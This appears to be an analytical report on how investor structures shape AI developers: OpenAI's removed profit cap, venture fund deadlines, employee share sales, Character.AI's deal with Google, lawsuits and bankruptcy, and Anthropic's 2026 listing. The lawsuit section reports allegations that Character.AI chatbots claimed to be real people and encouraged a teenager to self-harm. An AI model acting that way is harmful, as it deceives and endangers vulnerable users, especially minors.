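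Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI includes $35 billion that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Unlike a venture capital firm, Amazon has no ten-year fund to wind up, but this condition gives OpenAI a similar reason to hurry. The pressure has not been decisive so far. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that when OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, it said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

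### Could OpenAI have kept the cap?

One explanation for the removal is that no company could have raised as much money as OpenAI needed while capping investors' returns. OpenAI said in 2025 that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. Deutscher notes that by July 2026 OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centers. Its rivals offered shares without a cap, so investors who disliked OpenAI's terms could easily go elsewhere.

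A cap on returns makes capital more expensive. Suppose an investor is considering a $10 billion stake with a 50 percent chance of becoming worthless, a 40 percent chance of being worth $20 billion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $120 billion. The average is $20 billion. A 6x cap cuts the best result to $60 billion and the average to $14 billion. To bring the average back to $20 billion, the investor would need 75 percent more shares for the same money, and existing owners would have to give up those shares. A 100x cap would not affect this investor.

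OpenAI might therefore have kept a high cap at little cost, although such a cap would barely have constrained its newer investors. Its separately negotiated caps were also unsuitable for a stock market, where shares must be interchangeable. A uniform limit on the total payout per share would have solved that problem.

The other explanation is that investors negotiated the removal of a limit that protected the public. The clawback terms support this, since OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars under the caps on the condition that it restructure. That condition makes the rounds poor evidence for either explanation, because nobody knows how much the same investors would have invested if OpenAI had refused. But the investors' stated demand was an end to nonprofit control, and they didn't fully get it. SoftBank still invested another $30 billion in 2026, so it evidently accepted uncapped shares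 and a nonprofit whose veto mainly covers safety.

The first explanation is more convincing for the low caps and the second for the high ones. In both cases, the public clearly lost the nonprofit's claim on the largest possible profits. It is less clear that the public lost any protection from accidents. The 100x cap would have made first-round investors more cautious only once their stakes had grown enormously, and by then they owned a small part of the company and had never had a vote in it.

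### Evidence that the cap affected safety

No public evidence connects the cap to a decision to delay a model, test it for longer or release it. The most convincing proof would be minutes or messages, written at the time, in which a director, executive or investor gave the cap as a reason to accept a costly delay. It would also help to know whether first-round investors who had reached their caps pressed less hard for growth in 2024 and 2025 than newer investors who had not.

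Researchers could also compare how OpenAI's safety testing changed after October 2025 with how testing changed at Anthropic and Google over the same period. Akey and Appel made a similar comparison of factories before and after the Bestfoods ruling. If testing became shorter only at OpenAI, the removal of the cap would be one possible cause. But the conversion also changed the directors' duties, and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of removing the cap.

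The rule that replaced the cap should be easier to check. If the safety committee halted a release that would have made a lot of money, that would show the rule can work against shareholders' interests. California requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, but the agreement does not require the report to list the releases the committee stopped or allowed.

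## Ten-year funds and early share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI capped how much its early investors could make, and venture funds also have a limited time in which to make it. That deadline might lead a fund to push a company into releasing products or listing its shares too soon. Economists have found, mostly in data from before OpenAI existed, that deadlines change how venture investors behave. But employees and one bankrupt investor sold billions of dollars of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before either company listed, so a shareholder who needs cash doesn't always have to hurry the company.

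### Young venture firms list companies early

A new venture firm has few results to show when it tries to raise its next fund. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, argued that young venture firms therefore take companies public early to build a reputation, and tested this on 433 American IPOs. Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, reprints the main averages, which cover IPOs from 1978 to 1987.

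| Average | Venture firm under 6 years old | Venture firm 6 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Company's age at listing | 55.1 months | 79.6 months |
| Venture firm's time on its board | 24.5 months | 38.8 months |
| Rise in share price on first day | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Time until venture firm's next fund | 16.0 months | 24.2 months |
| Size of next fund (1997 dollars) | $87.9 million | $136.6 million |

A large first-day rise is bad for the existing owners because it means the company sold its shares too cheaply. Companies backed by young venture firms raised $18.3 million on average, so the extra 6.3 percentage points of first-day rise cost their owners about $1.2 million. Venture funds owned roughly a third of these companies before the listing and would have lost about $370,000 of that, most of it their limited partners' money. A 2 percent fee on the next fund would bring the venture firm about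 $1.8 million a year. If an early listing helped it raise that fund, the firm could gain overall while nearly all the company's other owners lost money.

Pinheiro offers a different explanation. A young venture firm has few partners, so it may have to take one company public to make time for another. The two explanations are hard to separate, since young firms tend to lack both staff and reputation.

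Studies in other countries partly support Gompers. In *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets*, Hibara and Mathew (2004) examined 318 Japanese listings from 2000 to 2002. Companies with young venture firms as their main backers listed at an average age of 12.3 years, compared with 21.6 years for the rest, and their shares were more underpriced. More than half of them used two new exchanges with easier rules, but the age difference remained after Hibara and Mathew adjusted for the exchange. A British study they cite also found earlier listings, but no extra cost to the venture firm.

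This research concerns the age of the venture firm and probably applies only weakly to the largest AI developers. Many of their backers, such as Sequoia and Khosla Ventures, already have well-known successes to show limited partners. A small new firm that needed a quick success would have little power over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What changes as a fund gets older

Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea (2011), in *VC Funds*, modeled a fund whose general partner has to sell any unfinished companies when the fund ends. The general partner learns midway how good a company is and how long it will take to succeed, but the limited partners and outside buyers don't know this.

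Suppose half of the unfinished companies for sale are worth $100 million and the other half are worth nothing. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $50 million for each. A GP who keeps a fifth of the proceeds gets $10 million for a worthless company, and so has a good reason to keep it going until the sale. The GP also gets only $10 million for a promising but slow company, instead of $20 million, a fifth of its true value. If looking after that company takes time that the GP values at $12 million, the GP will abandon it.

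In *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon* (2005), an earlier version of the work, Kandel and colleagues put the resulting loss at 10 to 25 percent of the value the fund could have created. That range comes from their assumptions, not from fund records. In their model, the GP also keeps bad companies alive for too long and gives up on good ones that need more time. An AI developer that wanted two more years for safety testing could be one of the good companies the GP gives up on.

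Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, studied 46,673 investments by 3,435 North American funds. Funds past their third year picked companies that averaged 5.1 years old, while younger funds picked companies that averaged 1.6. The effect was much smaller once Barrot adjusted for other differences, such as the fund's size and earlier successes. Moving from a fund's first year to its fourth then raised the age of the companies it chose by 8 to 16 percent, or two to four months for a two-year-old company.

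Barrot found no such effect among corporate investors or "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds and have no fixed end date. This suggests that the deadline, and not just a manager's growing experience, caused the change.

Companies chosen by younger funds also increased their patenting faster, by 17 to 25 percent for the same difference in fund age. These companies may have been more inventive, or at an earlier stage, when patenting grows quickly. Fund deadlines can also steer money away from slow projects. In a 2011 NVCA survey that Barrot cites, close to 40 percent of venture firms said they had moved money away from companies working on serious diseases because regulators took so long to approve treatments.

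These results are about which companies a fund chooses, so they don't show that an ageing fund hurries a company it already owns. The effect of fund age was about a quarter weaker after a strong year for technology shares than after a poor one, presumably because young companies were easier to sell. In the 2017 published version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, Barrot adds that managers whose funds did well early later chose less innovative companies. That fits the earlier argument that a GP already likely to earn carried interest has less reason to gamble.

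Studies agree less about how the companies turn out. In *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues found that companies backed early in a fund's life were more likely to go public or be acquired, partly because they got more follow-on money and closer monitoring. Barrot found a small effect of 2.4 percentage points in the opposite direction. If Montag and colleagues are right, a company that takes money from an old fund may get less supervision as well as less time.

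In theory, a fund's deadline matters only if the fund can't sell its stake at a fair price whenever it likes. Barrot argues that the deadline does matter, because buyers know less than the fund does about a young company. By 2024, however, plenty of investors wanted to buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who sold early

Most known early sellers were employees. The Chinese news report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026) gives the amounts for OpenAI's last three tender offers.

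| Sellers | Date | Sum | Company's valuation | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's bankruptcy estate (Anthropic shares) | March 2024 | $884 million | About $18 billion | An Abu Dhabi fund and others |
| FTX's bankruptcy estate (Anthropic shares) | Mid-2024 | $452 million | About $18 billion | G Squared and others |
| OpenAI staff | Late 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI staff | October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and others |
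| Anthropic staff | Early 2026 | Less than $6 billion | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI staff | August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

OpenAI had also completed the tender offer that Altman's 2023 dismissal put in doubt, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Anthropic reportedly bought back shares from its staff in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, letting each person sell up to a fifth of their holding, to a maximum of $2 million. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff at the two companies had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026.

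Although these sums are large for the employees, the shares sold are a small part of each company. Each of the three OpenAI sales in the table involved about 1 percent of the company's shares. Some Anthropic employees chose not to sell any. Investors had reportedly offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic shares in early 2026, but staff sold less, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing.

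Venture firms were among the buyers in OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 tender offers, so they were increasing their stakes while employees reduced theirs. Funds can also sell their own shares privately, usually with the company's consent, but they rarely disclose these sales, and no comparable total exists for them. The tender offers therefore provide little evidence of whether venture funds were selling early.

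In the August 2026 sale, OpenAI spent $7 billion of its own money to buy shares, equal to nearly 6 percent of the $122 billion it had raised in March. It could have spent that money on computing power or safety research. But employees who have held shares for years may owe tax on them or want to buy a house, and a company that never lets them sell may lose them to a rival.

Control over these sales also gives a company power over its staff. In May 2024, OpenAI admitted that its exit papers had included a threat to cancel former employees' vested shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI could also have shut those who refused out of tender offers. It dropped the threat and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. An employee who has already sold some shares has less to fear from such a threat and can more easily afford to resign over a safety dispute.

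The FTX estate was the early seller with the clearest deadline. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and held about 8 percent of the company when the managers of its bankruptcy began to sell. They needed cash to repay FTX's customers and other creditors, and raised about $1.34 billion by selling shares at $30 each. A fund linked to Abu Dhabi's government bought $500 million of the shares. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, so the estate couldn't necessarily sell to the highest bidder.

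The sale was expensive for the estate in hindsight. Even if later share issues had halved its stake to 4 percent, the stake would have been worth $40 billion once Anthropic was worth $1 trillion. But the sale let an owner that urgently needed cash leave more than two years before the listing, without Anthropic having to sell itself or release anything sooner. FTX's shares carried no votes, so the estate couldn't have demanded either. A venture fund with a board seat might have had more influence.

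### Whether selling early makes an investor careless

Even an investor who plans to sell next month has a reason to worry about an accident next year, because the buyer will pay less for the shares if an accident is likely to damage the company.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. Skipping a safety test to release a model early would raise its value to $101 billion if nothing went wrong, but would also add a chance of a disaster that wiped out the company and did $10 trillion of damage. The table shows the effect on an investor who owns 1 percent, for two sizes of that added chance, assuming the victims could collect everything the company was worth.

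| Average effect of skipping the test | 2% chance of disaster | 0.1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the shares | −$10.2 million | +$9.0 million |
| Investor sells to a buyer who knows about the test | −$10.2 million | +$9.0 million |
| Investor sells to a buyer who doesn't know | +$10.0 million | +$10.0 million |
| Harm to outsiders that nobody pays for | $198 billion | $9.9 billion |

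An investor who sells early to a well-informed buyer has the same reason to want the test as a long-term owner. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the buyer pays $10.2 million less for the shares, which is what the seller would have lost on average by keeping them. The simplest version of the complaint, that investors who can leave early don't care what happens later, is therefore wrong about losses to the company itself.

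The share price leaves out most of the harm to other people. When the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, a fully informed buyer will still pay $9 million more for the shares if the developer skips the test. The $9.9 billion of unpaid harm doesn't lower the price, because neither the buyer nor the company will ever have to pay it. Limited liability causes this, so a longer fund term wouldn't change it, even if the investor kept the shares for 50 years.

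An early sale makes skipping a test more attractive when the seller knows more than the buyer. In the 2 percent case, an investor who can hide the missing test gains $10 million by skipping it, while one who keeps the shares would lose $10.2 million. Buyers may suspect that some developers cut corners and lower their offers for all of them, as in the model by Kandel and colleagues. Lower offers protect buyers on average, but they don't reward the developer that ran the test.

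This matters a lot for AI because outsiders find it hard to judge how safe an unreleased model is. A large investor such as SoftBank can ask for internal test results before it buys, though it may not get them or know how to interpret them. Employees may know more than any investor. When OpenAI buys back its own shares, it should know at least as much as the sellers, so it is less likely to overpay because of hidden safety problems.

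A law making shareholders pay for the unpaid harm would help only if they couldn't avoid the bill by selling their shares. Suppose that, as in Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, shareholders owed damages in proportion to their holdings, and the bill went to whoever owned the shares on the day of the disaster. The owner of 1 percent would owe about $99 billion. With a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, a buyer rich enough to pay would want a $99 million discount, and the seller would lose about $90 million overall by skipping the test. But a buyer with only $500 million of other assets would want a discount of just $500,000, and the seller would gain about $8.5 million. The shares would therefore tend to pass to buyers who couldn't pay the full damages. Holding past owners liable for decisions made while they held the shares would stop them from avoiding the bill this way, as long as a court could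 still find them and their money.

All of this assumes that the decision comes before the sale. Someone who has sold every share but still works at the company neither gains nor loses from its later share price, so they are indifferent to its profits. They are not necessarily reckless, and may still care about their reputation or other people. Most employees who took part in the tender offers probably kept enough shares to have a strong interest in the price.

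### Ways to wait longer

Extensions are so common that only about 7 percent of venture funds finish within ten years and the median fund takes slightly more than 14, according to Institutional Investor's *The new reality of the 14 year venture capital fund*.

Moving a company into a new vehicle, called a continuation fund, typically adds about five more years. Some firms have gone further, including Sequoia, which in 2021 set up an open-ended fund that can hold shares indefinitely, even after a company lists. Barrot's results for evergreen funds suggest that such a structure can remove the effect of a deadline, although GPs who choose it may already have been more patient.

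Secondary sales can also relieve the pressure of a fund's deadline. The buyer is sometimes another venture fund or a mutual fund, as *Going public with IPOs and SPAC mergers* notes. The buyer may have its own deadline, but that countdown starts later.

These options work best for the most sought-after companies, and a shortage of exits elsewhere may increase the pressure on those companies to list. Garfinkle (2026), in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, quotes a PitchBook analyst as saying in November 2026 that listings remained closed to all but a very select group of companies, such as SpaceX and Anthropic. Limited partners were still waiting for cash. A GP whose other companies can't list has more reason to want a listing from the one that can.

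For the largest developers, though, the need for new money seems a more likely reason to list than the age of any fund. A secondary sale pays existing shareholders but raises no money for the company. Anthropic had committed to spending $518 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to a draft prospectus described in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026). OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors to last until a listing in 2027. Altman attributed the wait to concerns about model safety, which Dotan and colleagues treat as spin. But they also report that OpenAI scrapped plans for a rollout of its Astra model that week because of safety concerns. In that case at least, OpenAI was willing to hold back a product while raising money.

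### Safe Superintelligence: venture money without a product

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that venture investors always want quick results. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

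Investors including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz gave it $1 billion that September, at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had no revenue and had told investors not to expect any soon, so these funds were willing to back a developer that might not sell anything for years.

The company's valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months, so its investors didn't have to wait years for a result they could use. A general partner could show that gain to limited partners when raising the next fund, even though nobody had received any cash. Rising valuations can therefore make investors patient about products, but that patience may run out if valuations stop rising.

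The plan has also become less firm. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, after Meta tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. He didn't blame investors for this. The company still had no product on sale at the end of 2025. It is only one company, and few founders have the reputation to raise $3 billion on such terms.

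### Is ten years short?

AI developers expect major advances well within the usual ten-year term of a venture fund. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the most serious risks arrive with systems like these, a fund that started in 2023 will be only about halfway through its term. Unless it has sold its shares early, it will still hold them then and will lose its investment if the company is destroyed.

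The fund may still be impatient, because it needs a high return for each year it waits. Suppose a developer could reduce its risk of being wiped out by delaying a release six months, with no other downside. An investor who requires 8 percent a year would favor the delay if it removed at least a 3.8 percent chance of ruin. For an investor who requires 20 percent, the threshold would be 8.7 percent. An open-ended fund that required the same returns would make the same choices, so abolishing the ten-year term alone wouldn't make investors patient.

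Competition can have just as large an effect. If rivals took 5 percent of the developer's value during those six months, even the investor who requires a return of only 8 percent a year would accept the delay only if it removed at least an 8.6 percent chance of ruin.

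## Character.AI: investors paid out, then lawsuits

An investor who sells shares to a well-informed buyer gets a lower price if lawsuits are likely, because the buyer will own the company when it has to pay for them. In August 2024, Google paid the shareholders of the chatbot company Character.AI without buying the company. Less than twelve weeks later, the mother of a boy who had died sued, and other families followed. The company went bankrupt in October 2026.

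### A product Google had declined to release

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. This account comes from the first lawsuit, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), where the judge had to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Its users chat with characters that imitate fictional heroes, celebrities or therapists.

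In March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, according to Sacra. The company had no revenue at the time (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google also became a backer in May, when it began supplying cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

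This is some evidence that venture money lets founders take risks an established employer won't. But Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in the same month as the funding round, so its caution didn't last long once it faced competition.

By early 2024 Character.AI had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. According to the lawsuit, the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds until August 2024. California's attorney general later counted more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors, out of more than 21 million, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

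Character.AI was popular but didn't earn enough to cover its computing costs. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to figures from its chief executive in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At that rate, the $193 million it had raised from investors would last 14 months. In September 2023 it was reportedly seeking hundreds of millions of dollars more at a valuation above $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but its last known valuation before the Google deal was $1 billion. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) attributes the founders' return to Google to their weariness with raising money.

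### How a licence-and-hire deal pays shareholders

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a startup's technology and hires the startup's leaders and best researchers. The startup then passes most of the licence fee to its shareholders, as a dividend or by buying back their shares. It keeps its name, its product, its remaining staff and some of the cash. Because the large company hasn't bought the startup's shares or business, the startup normally remains responsible for any harm it caused before the deal.

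Character.AI announced such a deal with Google on August 2, 2024. The price was $2.7 billion, according to the lawsuit. Google hired the two founders and about 30 researchers from a staff of roughly 130, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still use its own models, but it decided to stop developing them and rely on free ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

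Investors received about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the price in the 2023 round, according to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. techyes reports that Google paid them the value of their shares, although no shares formally changed hands. According to Sun (2024), employees who stayed would also get $88 for each share they earned until July 2026, paid from the licence fee.

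A fund that invested $10 million in the March 2023 round would therefore have received about $25 million about 17 months later. A typical general partner's carried interest on the $15 million profit would be $3 million. One investor, the venture firm Homebrew, thanked Shazeer that month in *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024).

A return of 2.5 times the money invested is a modest success by venture standards. The sale is weak evidence about the investors' appetite for risk. Investors who always preferred to gamble might have held out for a company worth $20 billion, but that was no longer possible once the founders wanted to leave.

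Two similar deals had come just before. Microsoft paid $650 million in March 2024 to bring over the founders and dozens of staff from the AI startup Inflection, and in June Amazon hired several founders and employees from another, Adept. According to the Reuters piece by Gold, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and Adept $415 million. Microsoft's payment was half of what Inflection had raised, so it couldn't have repaid investors in full on its own. Such deals can limit losses for investors and founders as well as bring them profits. Regulators were already examining both the Microsoft and Amazon deals, according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024).

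The structure of a deal matters more than its price to people with injury claims. Suppose a startup's only assets are technology and staff worth $1 billion to a buyer, and its product has already caused $200 million of harm for which nobody has yet sued.

| | Shareholders receive | Victims can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Informed buyer purchases the company | $800 million | $200 million |
| Buyer licenses and hires, startup keeps $50 million | $950 million | $50 million |

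The buyer of the whole company pays $200 million less because it will own the business that owes the damages. The buyer in the licence-and-hire deal expects the claims to stay with the company, so it has no reason to ask for a discount. In this example, the licence-and-hire deal moves $150 million from victims to shareholders without creating any extra value.

### The rulings in Florida

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became deeply attached to its characters. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October, 81 days after the deal. She alleged that the app had caused his death and was a defective product, partly because it had no age checks and its characters insisted they were real people. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued. Fortune (2026)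 reports that in one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, but Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold that this early in the case. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

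Google argued that it had only invested in Character.AI and provided it with services. Conway allowed two claims against Google. One was that it supplied a defective component, the underlying model, and helped build it into the app. The other was that it aided and abetted Character.AI, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia had alleged that Google's researchers knew the dangers of such models and that Google tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs.

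Both claims depended on Google's earlier involvement, so a buyer with no such history would have been much harder to sue. Google told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia replied that they and the company were in effect the same, and alleged that they had gone back to Google and left behind a shell. Conway gave her time to gather evidence for this argument, so the founders stayed in the case for the time being.

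Neither Garcia nor the Texas and Colorado families sued a venture firm. They all sued the same five defendants: the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and both founders in January 2026, but no investors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

The law gives plaintiffs little reason to sue investors. Under the test Conway applied, a defendant isn't liable merely for being negligent or even reckless in not knowing about the wrongdoing. A fund whose partner read reports of injured children and kept helping the company might be liable, but a fund that never asked for such reports would be safer. This gives investors another reason not to look closely.

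### Settlement, then bankruptcy

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No court has found any of them liable. According to court filings cited in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the last approvals came on October 11, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Garcia permanently dropped her claims on October 15.

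The terms are secret, so nobody outside the case knows who paid. Garcia probably would not have given up her claims three days after the bankruptcy filing if she were still waiting for money from the company. Google, the founders or an insurer may have paid much of the money. If Google did, the early families were better off than the victims in the licence-and-hire example, but only because they had grounds to sue a rich company.

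Character.AI has little left to pay later claimants. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026 and entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it announced the winning bids for its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs offered over $32 million for the app, and Disney offered $20 million for a technology licence and some of the company's legal claims. The two bids total about 2 percent of the $2.5 billion valuation at which the shareholders had cashed out. Only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

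Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation of its law. At that rate, 25,000 violations would bring $50 million in penalties, more than all the cash from the two sales.

People who were injured but haven't sued may do even worse. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, the company told the court that its roughly 163 million past and present users were not creditors and that even emailing them all would cost too much. It planned to inform them through its blog and its platform. An injured former user could therefore miss the deadline for claims without hearing of it.

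In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it has also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims. Smirks and Pangs belongs to a venture fund, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale on those terms, new venture investors will own the app, and the old claims will stay with what remains of the bankrupt company.

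### Did the gains leave before the losses?

The payout came before the lawsuits but after the harm had begun. Setzer died five months before Character.AI announced the deal. No public evidence settles whether the directors knew about his death or similar cases. If they did, they distributed money that they had reason to think the company might need. Otherwise, the payout came before the lawsuits by luck.

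Dozens of states have told the bankruptcy court that the company knew its chatbots posed serious safety risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), but this allegation is about the company, not its investors. Garcia's Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025) cites an interview that Shazeer gave to Andreessen Horowitz's podcast in September 2023. The interview may show what Shazeer was willing to say in public, but it is little evidence of what the venture firm knew about injured children.

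The payout also can't easily explain how the company designed its app. In 2022 and 2023, when the company made the choices that Garcia complained about, the investors still had all their money in it and would have lost that money in a ruinous lawsuit. They couldn't have known that Google would pay them in 2024. At most, a fund might reasonably expect to be gone before the worst claims arrived, because venture funds always expect to leave within some years and injury suits take time.

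Character.AI's operating costs, as well as the lawsuits, contributed to its failure. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company also cited its legal costs, but it would have struggled even without them.

If a company pays its shareholders and leaves too little for its creditors, a US bankruptcy court can usually recover payments made in the two years before the company filed for bankruptcy. State laws often allow four years. Character.AI filed two years and ten weeks after it announced the deal, so a payment made in August 2024 would fall just outside the federal limit but within a four-year state limit.

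To get the money back, someone would have to prove that the payout left the company insolvent or with too little capital. That is hard to prove about a company that survived another two years. If Google paid the investors directly, the investors could also argue that the money had never belonged to Character.AI.

The case is a weaker guide to catastrophes. The victims were individual users who had agreed to the company's terms, so they weren't strictly outsiders, though a child can't bargain over such terms. Character.AI also wasn't a leading frontier developer, because it had already stopped developing its own models when Garcia sued. Adding Google as a defendant can make an enormous difference to a few families, but Google would be judgment-proof too if the damage reached many trillions of dollars.

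Most buyers also could not afford to pay out the investors in the largest developers this way. Those investors are more likely to sell their shares on the stock market, and whoever buys the shares will own part of the company if it is later sued.

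## Anthropic's 2026 listing: who gained, who decides and who bears the tail risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. Its investors needed the stock market because nobody could pay them out alone, as Google could with Character.AI's investors.

### The offering and its first two weeks

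When its offering closed, Anthropic had sold 1,103,351,354 new shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees, and existing holders had sold 23,648,646 shares for about $2 billion, or 2.1 percent of the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports give a total of about $81 billion because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of new non-voting shares at the same price.

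Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, above its planned range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading opened at $111.50, and the shares closed that day at $97.17. They closed at $82.79 on November 25 and $111.78 on December 2 (Lee, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*).

Reported valuations of Anthropic differ because some include shares that the company may still issue, for example to staff who hold stock options. About 13.4 billion shares exist, and the potential shares raise the count to roughly 18 billion. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.1 trillion on the lower count and $1.5 trillion on the higher one. At the first day's close, those figures were $1.3 trillion and about $1.75 trillion.

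Most existing holders have signed lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a set time after the listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Another 1.3 billion shares can be sold after four releases between December 15 and February 2, and about 1.7 billion more after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The rest become free to sell in stages over the following year.

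Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, says early staff sold $25 billion of shares in the first week. That looks more like an upper limit, since it is nearly the value of all the shares they were free to sell at $83 a share. Nobody has disclosed how much they sold.

### What the venture firms made

At least four venture firms held stakes worth more than ten times what they had paid: Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). Most of the amounts below come from a Reuters story, VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). The amounts for Sound come from a headline that Fortune ran beside Garfinkle's *Anthropic is now AI’s bellwether* (2026).

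| Firm | Invested | Value of stake at $83 a share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo | Just over $1 billion | $22–25 billion | Over 20x |
| Sound | $435 million | About $7 billion | 16x |
| Lightspeed | Over $3 billion | About $25 billion | About 8x |
| Iconiq | $6.1 billion | No more than Lightspeed's | At most about 4x |
| Sequoia | $3 billion | Not disclosed | 1.6x to 3.9x, before dilution |

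The figures for Menlo conflict. Dina values Menlo's and Lightspeed's stakes at about $25 billion each, while Reuters' sources gave Menlo nearly 1.5 percent of the company and Lightspeed over 2 percent. Lightspeed's $25 billion stake is 2.2 percent of the 13.4 billion existing shares. Menlo's 1.5 percent would be worth less than $17 billion using that share count, but about $22 billion using the larger count. The $22 billion figure is more likely, because 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) calculated that Menlo had made about 21 times its money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It also fits Reuters' ranking of Iconiq, not Menlo, as the second-largest financial investor.

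Sequoia's multiple is low because it invested late. It turned Anthropic down at lower valuations, then invested at valuations of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

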